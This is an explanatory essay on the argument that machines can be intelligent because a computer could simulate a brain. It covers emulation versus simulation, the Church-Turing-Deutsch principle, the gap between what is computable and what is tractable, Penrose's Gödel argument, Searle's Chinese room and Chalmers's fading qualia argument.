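# The "simulate everything" argument for machine intelligence, and what simulating a brain would cost

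## The argument step by step, and the terms it needs

The "simulate everything" argument for machine intelligence starts from the claim that a brain is a physical system. A computer can in principle simulate any physical system, so a computer could simulate a brain, and a good enough simulation would be as intelligent as the brain. The argument is attractive because it requires no theory of intelligence. Someone who doesn't know how brains produce thought can still accept that copying everything a brain does would copy the thinking too.

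"Simulate everything" is an informal label for a family of arguments. Another name is the emulation argument, as in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system to any accuracy.
3. An accurate enough simulation of a brain would be as intelligent as the brain.
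4. So a machine can be intelligent.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sorted the best-known critics roughly by the premise they reject. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more than machines. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computing machine could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block allowed that a computer might emulate a brain but denied that the result would therefore have a mind.

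The case for premise 1 is mostly biological. Every organ appears to consist of parts that behave and interact according to physical laws, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. The main objection is that something nonphysical steers the brain's activity. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, finds little evidence for this strong form but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

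In premise 2, "can" means that some program would reproduce the system's behaviour to any desired accuracy, given unlimited time and memory. A system is simulable in principle if this is true of it. The same condition applies to the conclusion, so premises 1 to 3 imply that some program would be intelligent if it ran on a machine with enough time and memory.

A shorter argument reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to universal simulation. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, observes that if the brain can think, it seems natural that a machine must be able to as well. That is true if "machine" means any artificial device, including one that uses the same physics as the brain. Premise 2 supports the stronger claim that an ordinary programmable computer could think.

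### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal steps that lead to them, at some chosen level of description. The level is the kind of component the model tracks, whether atoms, parts of neurons, whole neurons or brain regions.

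Their strict definition takes a system with a state x(t) that changes step by step under inputs I and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The model then goes through the same sequence of internal states as the original, and the agreement in outputs does not depend on a cleverly chosen G.

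Chaotic systems fail this definition because a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the model and the original no longer agree. Sandberg and Bostrom note that as few as three neurons can behave this way. They propose a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise. A model that meets this standard will not predict what a particular brain does days later, but it will do something the brain might equally well have done, which is all that premise 3 requires.

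*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) draws the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Premise 3 is therefore much more likely to hold for an emulation than for a simulation checked only against a limited record of behaviour.

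A whole brain emulation is an emulation of an entire brain, usually built from a scan of a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

### Three published versions

The physicist David Deutsch put the argument most boldly, in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon (abridged in Oxford Martin School, 2012). He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the full range of human mental abilities, "must be possible" because of the universality of computation. This is the principle that some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate whatever the laws of physics require physical objects to do, in as fine detail as anyone likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory".

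Deutsch keeps his conclusion within the limits set by the proviso. He names no machine, cost or date, and he does not propose simulating a brain as a way to build an AGI. In the same essay he wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades and that nobody was close to knowing what brains do, a failure he blamed on bad philosophy. This is consistent with his argument, because universality implies that a suitable program exists, not that anyone knows how to write it.

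Deutsch's version of premise 2, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computing device can simulate every physical process. In *The Mathematicians’ Misconception* (2018), Deutsch says that he proved it from quantum theory in 1985, with a quantum computer as the universal device. Nearly twenty years after that proof, the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, still considered the principle an open question for general relativity and for the standard model of particle physics. Deutsch adds that quantum and ordinary computers can compute the same functions of whole numbers and "differ only in speed". That difference doesn't affect a claim about what is possible in principle.

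Chalmers's version includes a timetable. He argues that the human brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it before long. Emulating it would produce AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that AI will exist before long, "absent defeaters". By "before long" he means within centuries, and the defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. He also stipulates that intelligence is to be measured by behaviour alone, which lets him postpone asking whether the emulation would be conscious.

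Chalmers gives two grounds for his claim about capacity. The first is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes, and therefore any machine, arbitrarily closely. The second is that science keeps improving its understanding of biological machines and its ability to simulate them, with no apparent limit. Only the second bears on dates, so the words "before long" depend on extrapolating from past progress. Chalmers was cautious about such forecasts. He reported that most neuroscientists seemed to find the emulation timetables of the day too optimistic, and he thought that finding the right algorithms was a bigger obstacle than hardware.

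Sandberg and Bostrom are the most explicit about the gap. They begin from the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute every function that a physical system can compute. If brain activity is such a function, a Turing machine can compute it. They call this the basis for brain emulation, and add in the next sentence that even if the thesis is true, it does not show the computation to be feasible. What else emulation needs, they list as further assumptions. Among them are:

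- scale separation: at some level between atoms and the whole brain, finer detail stops mattering to the brain's function;
- component tractability: researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately;
- simulation tractability: a computer that people could really build can run the model;
- brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, and the rest of the body can be left out.

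Any of these could be false even if the brain is computable. The roadmap also ranks criteria for success, which help define "accurate enough" in premise 3. The argument for machine intelligence needs only what Sandberg and Bostrom call a species-generic emulation, one with the full range of typical human behaviour and learning ability. Reproducing a particular person's memories and skills is a higher level of success that the argument doesn't require.

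### Possible and tractable

Readers of the argument often take one more step:

5. So machine intelligence can be built this way.

This does not follow from 4. A task is tractable if people could carry it out with the time, memory, energy and data they could realistically have, and premises 1 to 3 include no claims about any of these.

Chess is an example of a problem that is solvable in principle but far from tractable. If the rules make every game end after a finite number of moves, a very simple program can play perfectly. It follows every possible line of play to the end and works backwards, choosing at each turn the move with the best guaranteed result. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are around 10^120 possible games. A machine that checked 10^18 games a second would need 10^102 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Many games pass through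 the same positions, so a better program would evaluate each position only once. There are roughly 10^44 positions, which cuts the work by 76 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the job would still take hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

Computers nevertheless beat the best human players by examining a small fraction of the possible continuations and estimating the value of the positions they reach. Exhaustive search is hopeless for a task that other methods do very well, and the same could turn out to be true of brain simulation. In that case 4 would be true, 5 would be false, and intelligent machines would come from another method. Chalmers likewise says that his arguments do not settle how AI will first arrive, and he lists machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming alongside emulation.

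Running a model of a particular brain takes time, and somebody also has to measure that brain first. Theorems about universal computers don't provide those measurements.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram, for example, took the further step. In a 2009 TED talk he said that he had worked out how to simulate an entire human brain on supercomputers within ten years, as the director of a documentary about his project recalled in Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*. The ten years ran out in 2019, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still placed human brain emulation at the proof-of-concept stage. One critic, in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, argued that the lack of a clear criterion for success could be a fatal flaw, because comparing a simulation with a real brain becomes useful only when the simulation is already close to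 one. The missed deadline shows that step 5 needs evidence of its own, though it does not prove that the method can never work.

Some arguments for step 5 are better than a bare appeal to physics. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that ordinary AI research has to find substitutes for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does. Emulation needs a substitute only for what brain cells do, which is to take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. Emulation therefore requires less understanding, but this doesn't settle how much measurement and computing it would take. On measurement, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes new laboratory stains and software that make neurons much easier to trace, but warns that scaling such methods to human brains may still prove a challenge.

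### The brain in numbers

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on about 20 watts. It contains about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. The neurons connect to one another at between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron.

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid around it. Signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage. If it rises past a threshold, protein pores in the membrane, called ion channels, open and let sodium ions rush in. The voltage swings positive for about a thousandth of a second, and this pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the cell's long output fibre, the axon. Where the axon meets another neuron there is a synapse, usually a gap far too narrow to see with an ordinary microscope. When the spike arrives, the axon's end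 releases chemicals called neurotransmitters into the gap. They bind to receptors on the second neuron and open or close channels there, making it more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the strength of the synapse, and it changes with experience. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the resulting networks as controlled by "a menagerie of molecules", which cells release on precise timescales.

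Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s for a mouse neuron, depending on how simple the model of the cell is. An older, cruder estimate in Scientific American puts the whole human brain at 10^15 operations per second or more, assuming that each synapse handles one spike per second and that nothing else counts as computation. The same article cautions that the brain may also process information at many levels below and above neurons and synapses, in which case counting spikes leaves out part of the computation.

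## Can a computer simulate any physical system in principle?

Premise 2 is that a computer can simulate any physical system to any accuracy. People often support it by citing the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in 1936. But the thesis holds only that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can work out by following exact rules with pencil and paper, without any insight. Neither Church nor Turing claimed that a Turing machine can reproduce the behaviour of every object in nature.

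John Searle, among others, conflated the two claims. He wrote in 1992 that a computer can simulate the brain's operations and that this follows trivially from Church's thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997, revised 2023), the arguments Church and Turing gave for their thesis do not support this. Several independent definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, but that does not support it either. The definitions were all attempts to capture what a person following rules can calculate, so their agreement is not evidence about what physical systems can do. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, also separates a mathematical thesis from a physical one, and defends only a modest version of the physical one.

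The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is the physical claim. Its truth depends on the laws of physics.

### What Deutsch showed in 1985

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, applied the principle to every finite system on which people could experiment. He required a universal machine that works "by finite means", which means that in each step only a finite part of it moves, following a rule that someone could write down in full. He also required the machine to simulate each system perfectly, so that some program makes it give the same results as the system, with the same probabilities, in every possible experiment.

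A Turing machine cannot simulate the systems of classical physics in this way, because the position of a classical particle can take any value on a continuous scale, and there are more such values than finite inputs to the machine. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. Its memory consists of quantum units, now called qubits, each of which can be in a superposition, or weighted combination, of two states. He showed that repeating a small set of basic operations in the right order can approximate, as closely as desired, any change that quantum theory allows in a finite set of isolated qubits.

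Deutsch used thermodynamics to get from a simulation "as close as anyone likes" to a "perfect" one. No real system is completely isolated, so its surroundings always add some randomness to its behaviour. A machine that chooses at random between several programs, with the right probabilities, can reproduce this noisy behaviour exactly, just as any point inside a triangle is a weighted average of its corners.

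The proof assumes that a finite list of numbers describes the system's quantum state. Deutsch concluded that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. He wrote that whether every finite system in nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. In 2018 he claimed, less cautiously, to have proved the principle. Premise 2 requires only an approximate simulation, and Deutsch's objection to Turing machines does not apply to approximations.

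### Feynman's conjecture and Lloyd's theorem

In *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982), the physicist Richard Feynman asked what kind of machine could simulate quantum physics. He set two rules. Each part of the machine must connect only to nearby parts, and the number of parts must grow only in proportion to the volume of space and time it simulates. A computer that calculates the probability of every possible arrangement of particles breaks the second rule, because the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of particles. Feynman therefore considered a machine that makes random choices and produces each outcome as often as it occurs in nature.

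He then showed that no ordinary machine can do this for quantum systems within his rules. Suppose an atom emits two photons in opposite directions, and a detector on each side sorts its photon into one of two channels according to its polarisation. When both detectors are at the same angle, the photons always go into matching channels. If the photons cannot influence each other, each must carry a fixed result for every angle. Turning a detector by 90° reverses the result, so the result must change at least once over three steps of 30°. Detectors set 30° apart can then match at most two-thirds of the time on average. Quantum theory predicts three-quarters, and experiments agree.

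Feynman proposed building the computer from quantum parts. He believed that suitable quantum machines could imitate any quantum system, "including the physical world", but he gave no proof. He was also unsure whether his scheme worked for fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons.

Lloyd (1996), in *Universal Quantum Simulators*, proved the conjecture for systems whose parts interact locally. A mathematical object called the Hamiltonian, H, determines how a quantum system changes over time. Lloyd considered systems in which H is a sum of terms H₁ + H₂ + … + H_ℓ and each term involves only a few of the system's variables. The quantum computer applies each term for a short time, one after another, and repeats the whole cycle n times:

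e^(iHt) ≈ (e^(iH₁t/n) e^(iH₂t/n) … e^(iH_ℓt/n))^n

In quantum mechanics the order of operations matters, so applying the terms in turn gives a slightly different result from applying them together. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of steps, so the programmer can make it as small as desired by taking more, shorter steps. Lloyd compares the method to parallel parking, in which a car that cannot move sideways gets into the space through many small movements forwards and backwards.

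The theorem covers the physics of ordinary matter well. Electric forces act between pairs of particles, so each of their terms involves only two particles. Lloyd's method handles fermions with modest extra computation and represents continuous quantities, such as position, to any chosen number of digits. He also extended it to open systems, such as brains, which exchange energy and noise with their surroundings. The extension works as long as the surroundings act locally and their influence does not persist indefinitely.

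### Why an ordinary computer can do it too

The state of n qubits is a list of 2^n complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each combination of 0s and 1s. In quantum mechanics, this list changes through multiplication and addition. An ordinary computer can store the amplitudes to as many digits as the user wants and do the same arithmetic. The list doubles in length with every added qubit, so the work soon becomes enormous, but premise 2 sets no limit on time or memory.

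Because quantum outcomes are random, the simulation needs one more step. The computer squares the size of each outcome's amplitude to get its probability, then uses random digits to pick an outcome. A single run will usually differ from what the real system did, but over many runs the outcomes occur in the right proportions. Feynman considered this good enough, since nobody can predict a single outcome in nature either.

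In *Can computers become conscious?* (2016), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allows the physical claim to refer to a probabilistic Turing machine, a Turing machine with a supply of random digits. Without these digits, the machine could calculate the probabilities but not produce truly random outcomes. Philosophers still debate whether physical randomness refutes the stricter version of the claim, which excludes random digits. The argument for machine intelligence can use the looser version, because engineers can connect a computer to a physical source of random digits.

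Feynman's photon example rules out only machines whose separate parts must produce their results without exchanging information. A program that stores the full list of amplitudes can calculate the joint probabilities for both detectors and sample both results together.

### What nobody has proved

Nielsen left two cases open in 2004: the standard model, which covers all known particles and forces except gravity, and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the general claim as open in its 2023 revision. Theorists sometimes assume it is true, as Wolpert (2024) does in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*.

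Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. The standard model is a quantum field theory, in which particles are disturbances in fields that fill all of space. Because a field has a value at every point, a computer has to replace continuous space with a lattice, a grid of separate points, and make the grid finer until the error is acceptable. Stephen Jordan, Keith Lee and John Preskill showed that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate some simplified field theories this way. When Aaronson discussed their work in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* (2017), it did not yet extend to gauge theories, the type to which the standard model belongs. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied under his post that she did not think such simulations were impossible, but that showing they are possible is difficult and nobody yet knew how to do it.

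The standard model is particularly hard to simulate on a lattice because it is "chiral", which means that it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Aaronson explains in *On whether we're living in a simulation* (2024) that putting a chiral theory on a lattice adds a symmetry that the real theory lacks. One way around this is to simulate a theory with an extra dimension of space, chosen so that the wanted theory appears on its boundary. Aaronson called this progress but did not claim that it had solved the problem.

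General relativity presents other difficulties, including singularities, where its equations break down. Physicists also have no accepted theory that combines it with quantum mechanics, so nobody can yet prove that a computer can simulate the laws of such a theory.

These gaps matter little for simulating brains. The chiral part of the standard model is the weak force, whose main effect under everyday conditions is a kind of radioactive decay. A brain simulation could treat the occasional decay of a potassium atom as a random event with a known rate. Newton's much simpler law describes gravity inside a head far more accurately than any brain model requires.

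### Systems that no computer can predict

Mathematicians and physicists have also described systems whose behaviour is partly uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate all of it. If a brain were such a system, premise 2 would not hold for it.

Infinitely precise quantities are one possible source of uncomputability. There are more real numbers than computer programs, so for most real numbers no program can print all the digits. If the voltage across a neuron's membrane were an exact real number, a Turing machine could store only a finite number of its digits, such as the first fifty. The missing digits would make the brain uncomputable only if the brain could use them reliably, and the random motion of molecules at body temperature changes digits well before the fiftieth. Chaos amplifies this disturbance along with the missing digits, so a simulation with the same kind of noise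 is still accurate enough for premise 3.

In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation, which describes sound, for example, can start from a state that a computer can calculate and evolve into one that it can't. When ripples converge on a point, the height of the wave there depends on how steep the ripples were at the start. A starting wave whose height is computable everywhere can still have an uncomputable steepness in some places, but only if it contains ever finer ripples without end. Whether such a starting state is physically possible is an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Sound waves in brain tissue can't start this way, because the tissue consists of atoms and has no ripples finer than the spacing between them.

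In quantum physics, a material's spectral gap is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest, and some materials have no gap. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, constructed models of quantum particles on an infinite lattice in which the existence of a gap depends on whether a particular Turing machine ever halts. No program can determine whether a machine halts for every Turing machine, so no program can determine for every such model whether it has a gap. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extends the result to more symmetrical models.

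In practice, the result means that people who simulate matter can go wrong by extrapolating from small samples. A finite lattice can seem to have no gap at every size they try, until a gap suddenly appears at some larger size. But the gap is uncomputable only for infinite lattices. A computer can calculate it for any finite lattice, and a brain has a finite number of atoms. Simulating a system also doesn't require answering every question about its eventual behaviour. A computer can run any program step by step even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

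Time limits matter for the same reason. In *The Machine as Data*, Cooper (2015) believes that digital models leave out important parts of reality, but he attributes the uncomputability of the halting problem to unbounded time and accepts that it disappears in a real, local setting. Some theorists have designed hypothetical computers that would use the slowing of time in strong gravity to get around the time limit, but nothing like that happens in a brain.

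### The finite-information reply

A more general reply to these examples comes from the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region of space can contain. For a system inside a surface of suitably defined area A, Deutsch gives the maximum number of distinguishable states as

N = exp(Ac³/4ħG)

where c is the speed of light, ħ is the reduced Planck constant of quantum theory and G is the gravitational constant. Aaronson puts the limit at about 10^69 qubits per square metre of surface. A sphere 20 cm across, large enough to hold a brain, has a surface of about 0.13 square metres, so the limit for a brain is around 10^68 qubits. If the bound is correct, a brain has no infinitely precise quantities, and it meets the main assumption of Deutsch's proof. Aaronson applies the same reasoning to the whole observable universe. He estimates that it amounts to about 10^122 qubits and that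 even a classical computer could simulate it to high precision, in roughly 2^(10^122) steps.

Physicists derive the bound from the second law of thermodynamics and thought experiments about black holes, and nobody has tested it directly. Ordinary thermodynamics also implies, without using gravity, that a brain contains a finite amount of information. The entropy of 1.4 kg of water at body temperature, roughly the mass of a brain, corresponds to about 6 × 10^26 bits.

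Neel Krishnaswami, a commenter on Aaronson's post, objected that the physical claim is almost empty if the universe is finite. A program can reproduce any finite system for a limited time by looking up the answers in a big enough table, which makes premise 2 easier to defend. But the table would be a simulation, not an emulation, so it would do little to support premise 3. Deutsch's and Lloyd's results are more useful because they provide programs that follow a system's state from one moment to the next.

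### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that human mathematical understanding is itself uncomputable. He set out the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*. It relies on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems, meaning fixed sets of axioms and rules of proof that a machine can apply mechanically. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent it cannot prove G(F), and so G(F) is true. The argument then runs:

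1. Suppose that some algorithm produces everything human mathematicians can establish. It corresponds to a formal system F.
2. Mathematicians can see that F is consistent.
3. They can therefore see that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F), so the mathematicians can establish something that F cannot. This contradicts step 1, so there is no such algorithm.

Aaronson rejects step 2. He is confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and fairly confident about the usual axioms of set theory, but he has no idea once certain very strong axioms are added. He forms these opinions by trial and error, and nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents a computer from doing the same. Turing gave much the same answer in a 1947 talk, which Cooper quotes, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

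Step 3 gives people no advantage over machines either. The mathematician reaches G(F) by assuming that F is consistent. As Aaronson points out in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 10.5*, a computer given the same assumption can also prove G(F).

A reader of that lecture, Michael Brazier, thought Penrose's argument shows only that if an algorithm can simulate human mathematicians, they cannot prove that it is consistent. Aaronson replied that Penrose means to rule out every algorithm, including ones that nobody understands. Brazier's weaker conclusion would not rule out brain emulation, because someone who copies a brain cell by cell doesn't have to prove that its mathematical beliefs are consistent. AI researchers already work with neural networks about which they can prove very little.

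At a symposium in 2016, Penrose offered a different argument, based on evolution. He said that an algorithm for producing mathematical truths would not have helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection must have given people a general capacity for understanding instead, and that understanding is not algorithmic. Aaronson answered that claims about what could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. Penrose also assumed his most important step, that understanding is not algorithmic, when a general capacity for understanding might itself be an algorithm.

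Aaronson credits Penrose with recognising that his conclusion requires new physics. Penrose looks for it where quantum mechanics meets gravity, and he and Stuart Hameroff propose that it affects tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Aaronson reports that when people ask Penrose for an example of uncomputable physics, he cites a 1980s paper by Robert Geroch and James Hartle. Some proposed theories of quantum gravity add up contributions from many four-dimensional shapes, and no algorithm can always tell whether two such shapes are equivalent. This is weak evidence that physics is uncomputable, because a different method of calculation might avoid the problem.

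### How secure the premise is for brains

A brain consists of nuclei and electrons that interact mainly through electric forces at about 37 °C. Quantum mechanics describes this kind of matter, and by the time of Aaronson's 2016 talk it had passed every test for about 90 years. A quantum computer can simulate such matter using Lloyd's method, and an ordinary computer can do the same calculation more slowly. The rule against copying an unknown quantum state exactly limits what people can learn about a particular brain, not what a computer can calculate.

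Anyone who rejects premise 2 for brains would therefore have to propose uncomputable physics that operates in warm tissue, changes how neurons behave and has not yet been detected. Penrose has made such a proposal, but his argument from Gödel's theorem gives little reason to accept it. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle remains unproved for nature as a whole, but for brains the premise is nearly as secure as the quantum theory of ordinary matter.

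## Would a simulated brain think?

Premise 3 is that an accurate enough simulation of a brain would be as intelligent as the brain. This can mean that the simulation would behave as intelligently, solving the same problems and learning the same skills. It can also mean that the simulation would be conscious, seeing red or feeling a headache as a person does. Philosophers call the felt qualities of such experiences qualia.

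The argument for machine intelligence depends only on the claim about behaviour, which is close to true by definition if one accepts premise 2. An emulation whose errors stay within the brain's own noise would solve physics problems about as often as the original person. It would need inputs and some way to act. Chalmers (2014) supposes in *Mind Uploading* that it has artificial eyes, ears and limbs, in either a physical or a virtual environment.

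Someone who doubts that an emulation would feel anything can still accept the conclusion that a machine could be intelligent, as long as "intelligent" refers to behaviour. Whether an emulation would have experiences matters mainly because it affects how people ought to treat it.

### Storms, sums and understanding

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to "leave us all drenched", and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. His argument covered more than conscious experience, because by understanding he meant having thoughts that are about something, such as hamburgers.

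Searle's main argument is a thought experiment called the Chinese room. He imagines himself in a locked room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. He knows no Chinese, but he follows the rules so well that people outside think a native speaker wrote his answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

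Searle also considered a program that simulates the firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who runs this program by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. A more detailed simulation wouldn't change his conclusion, because his argument applies to every program, whether it simulates neurons or atoms.

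A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese. But this shows only that the man wouldn't understand. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that nobody should expect the man to share the system's experiences, because he merely helps its parts affect one another.

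The comparison with weather also has a weakness, because simulating some things does produce them. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really adds and multiplies. A simulated chess player likewise makes real moves and can win a real game. Chalmers proposes that a good enough simulation preserves any property that depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. He calls these properties organisational invariants, and they include being a computer but not being wet.

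A simulation of intelligent behaviour is itself intelligent behaviour, just as a simulated game of chess is a real game. A brain controls behaviour by sending signals to muscles, and a computer can send equivalent signals to motors. If an emulation proves a theorem, the proof is as valid as a person's. Searle compares thinking to lactation, which no simulation can use to produce milk, but milk is a substance and not a behaviour. He accepts that machines can have abilities such as calculation, which he attributes to his desk adding machine, and he writes that a system could match a native speaker's answers without understanding them.

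Searle denies that a computer that prints "4" has any idea that "4" means 4. The calculator example doesn't refute this, since he thinks real calculators understand nothing either. Whether an emulation understands depends on what understanding is. If it is the ability to use an idea correctly, by drawing inferences from it and recognising what it applies to, an emulation has it. If it also requires a conscious grasp of meaning, the dispute is about whether experience is an organisational invariant, which nobody can check by watching the emulation's behaviour.

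Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A film of a brain and a table listing the right output for every input both lack the brain's causal organisation, but a running emulation might have it. In their view, anyone who denies that the emulation is conscious must identify the structure it lacks. They also prove that if experience depends only on this kind of organisation, then any system with the same organisation has the same experience. By their own account, the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, so it gives no independent reason to believe that experience depends only on this kind of organisation.

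### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's 1995 paper defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each one's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave, and Chalmers thinks describing individual neurons is probably enough.

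His first argument, called fading qualia, goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the principle is false, and that a silicon copy of a person, with the same organisation, has no experiences.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to electrical and chemical signals exactly as the neuron did. Replace its neighbour, and continue until no neurons remain. The organisation never changes, so the person's behaviour doesn't either.
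3. The person has rich experiences at the start and none at the end. Experience must therefore either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
4. If it vanishes at a single step, then swapping one neuron for a chip and back again would switch a whole field of experience off and on. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like this.
5. If it fades, then someone partway through the series has faint experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe talks about the players' bright red uniforms and his throbbing headache, but he experiences only a pale pink and a slight twinge. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about everything he feels.
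6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

This leaves open whether the copy's experiences are the same as the person's. In the second argument, called dancing qualia, Chalmers supposes that the copy sees blue where the person sees red. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so two stages in the series must differ in at most a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. Now surgeons install the silicon version of that tenth next to the original tissue, with a switch between them. Each flip changes the colour the person experiences. But his organisation is the same as if nobody had touched the switch, so he can't remark on the change or even be distracted by it. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

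In a later book, Searle imagined that a patient whose neurons were being gradually replaced might realise that he was going blind, yet hear his own voice say, against his will, that he could see a red object. Chalmers replies that this realisation would be a new belief, and that nothing in the patient's head could hold it because the remaining neurons work just as they did before.

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a rational, attentive person would notice a large change in experience. He says they make the principle plausible but doesn't claim they prove it. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects the assumption. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before. Performing the experiment wouldn't settle the matter. Chalmers himself says the person would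 certainly report no change, so the report would be weak evidence about experience.

Another objection is that the replacement parts may be impossible to make. Chalmers considers some obstacles, such as a lack of room for the chips, merely technical. He says that if silicon could not do a neuron's job at all, no silicon copy could have the same organisation as the brain, and his principle, which applies only to systems that share an organisation, would be unaffected. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only systems made of neurons, glia and similar materials can be conscious.

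This defence saves the principle but makes it less useful, because if only living tissue can have the right organisation, the principle gives no reason to think that a computer could be conscious. How much this matters for emulation depends on why the parts are impossible. An emulation only has to calculate what each cell would do, not connect chips to living cells. Which of a neuron's details the calculation must include is a separate question.

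### Integrated information theory

Chalmers extends his argument from a brain made of chips to a single machine that does all the work. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny workers, who gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records of each component's state until only one worker is left. He concludes that the system would still be conscious. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that it would not.

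Integrated information theory starts from features that its supporters believe every experience has, such as unity, and works out what a physical system must be like to have them. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in ways that do not reduce to the effects of separate parts. The measure of this is integrated information, or Φ, which depends only on the system's physical causal structure. Billions of neurons in a brain act on one another directly, whereas a conventional computer emulating a brain stores the neurons as numbers in memory, which processors fetch and update according to a program.

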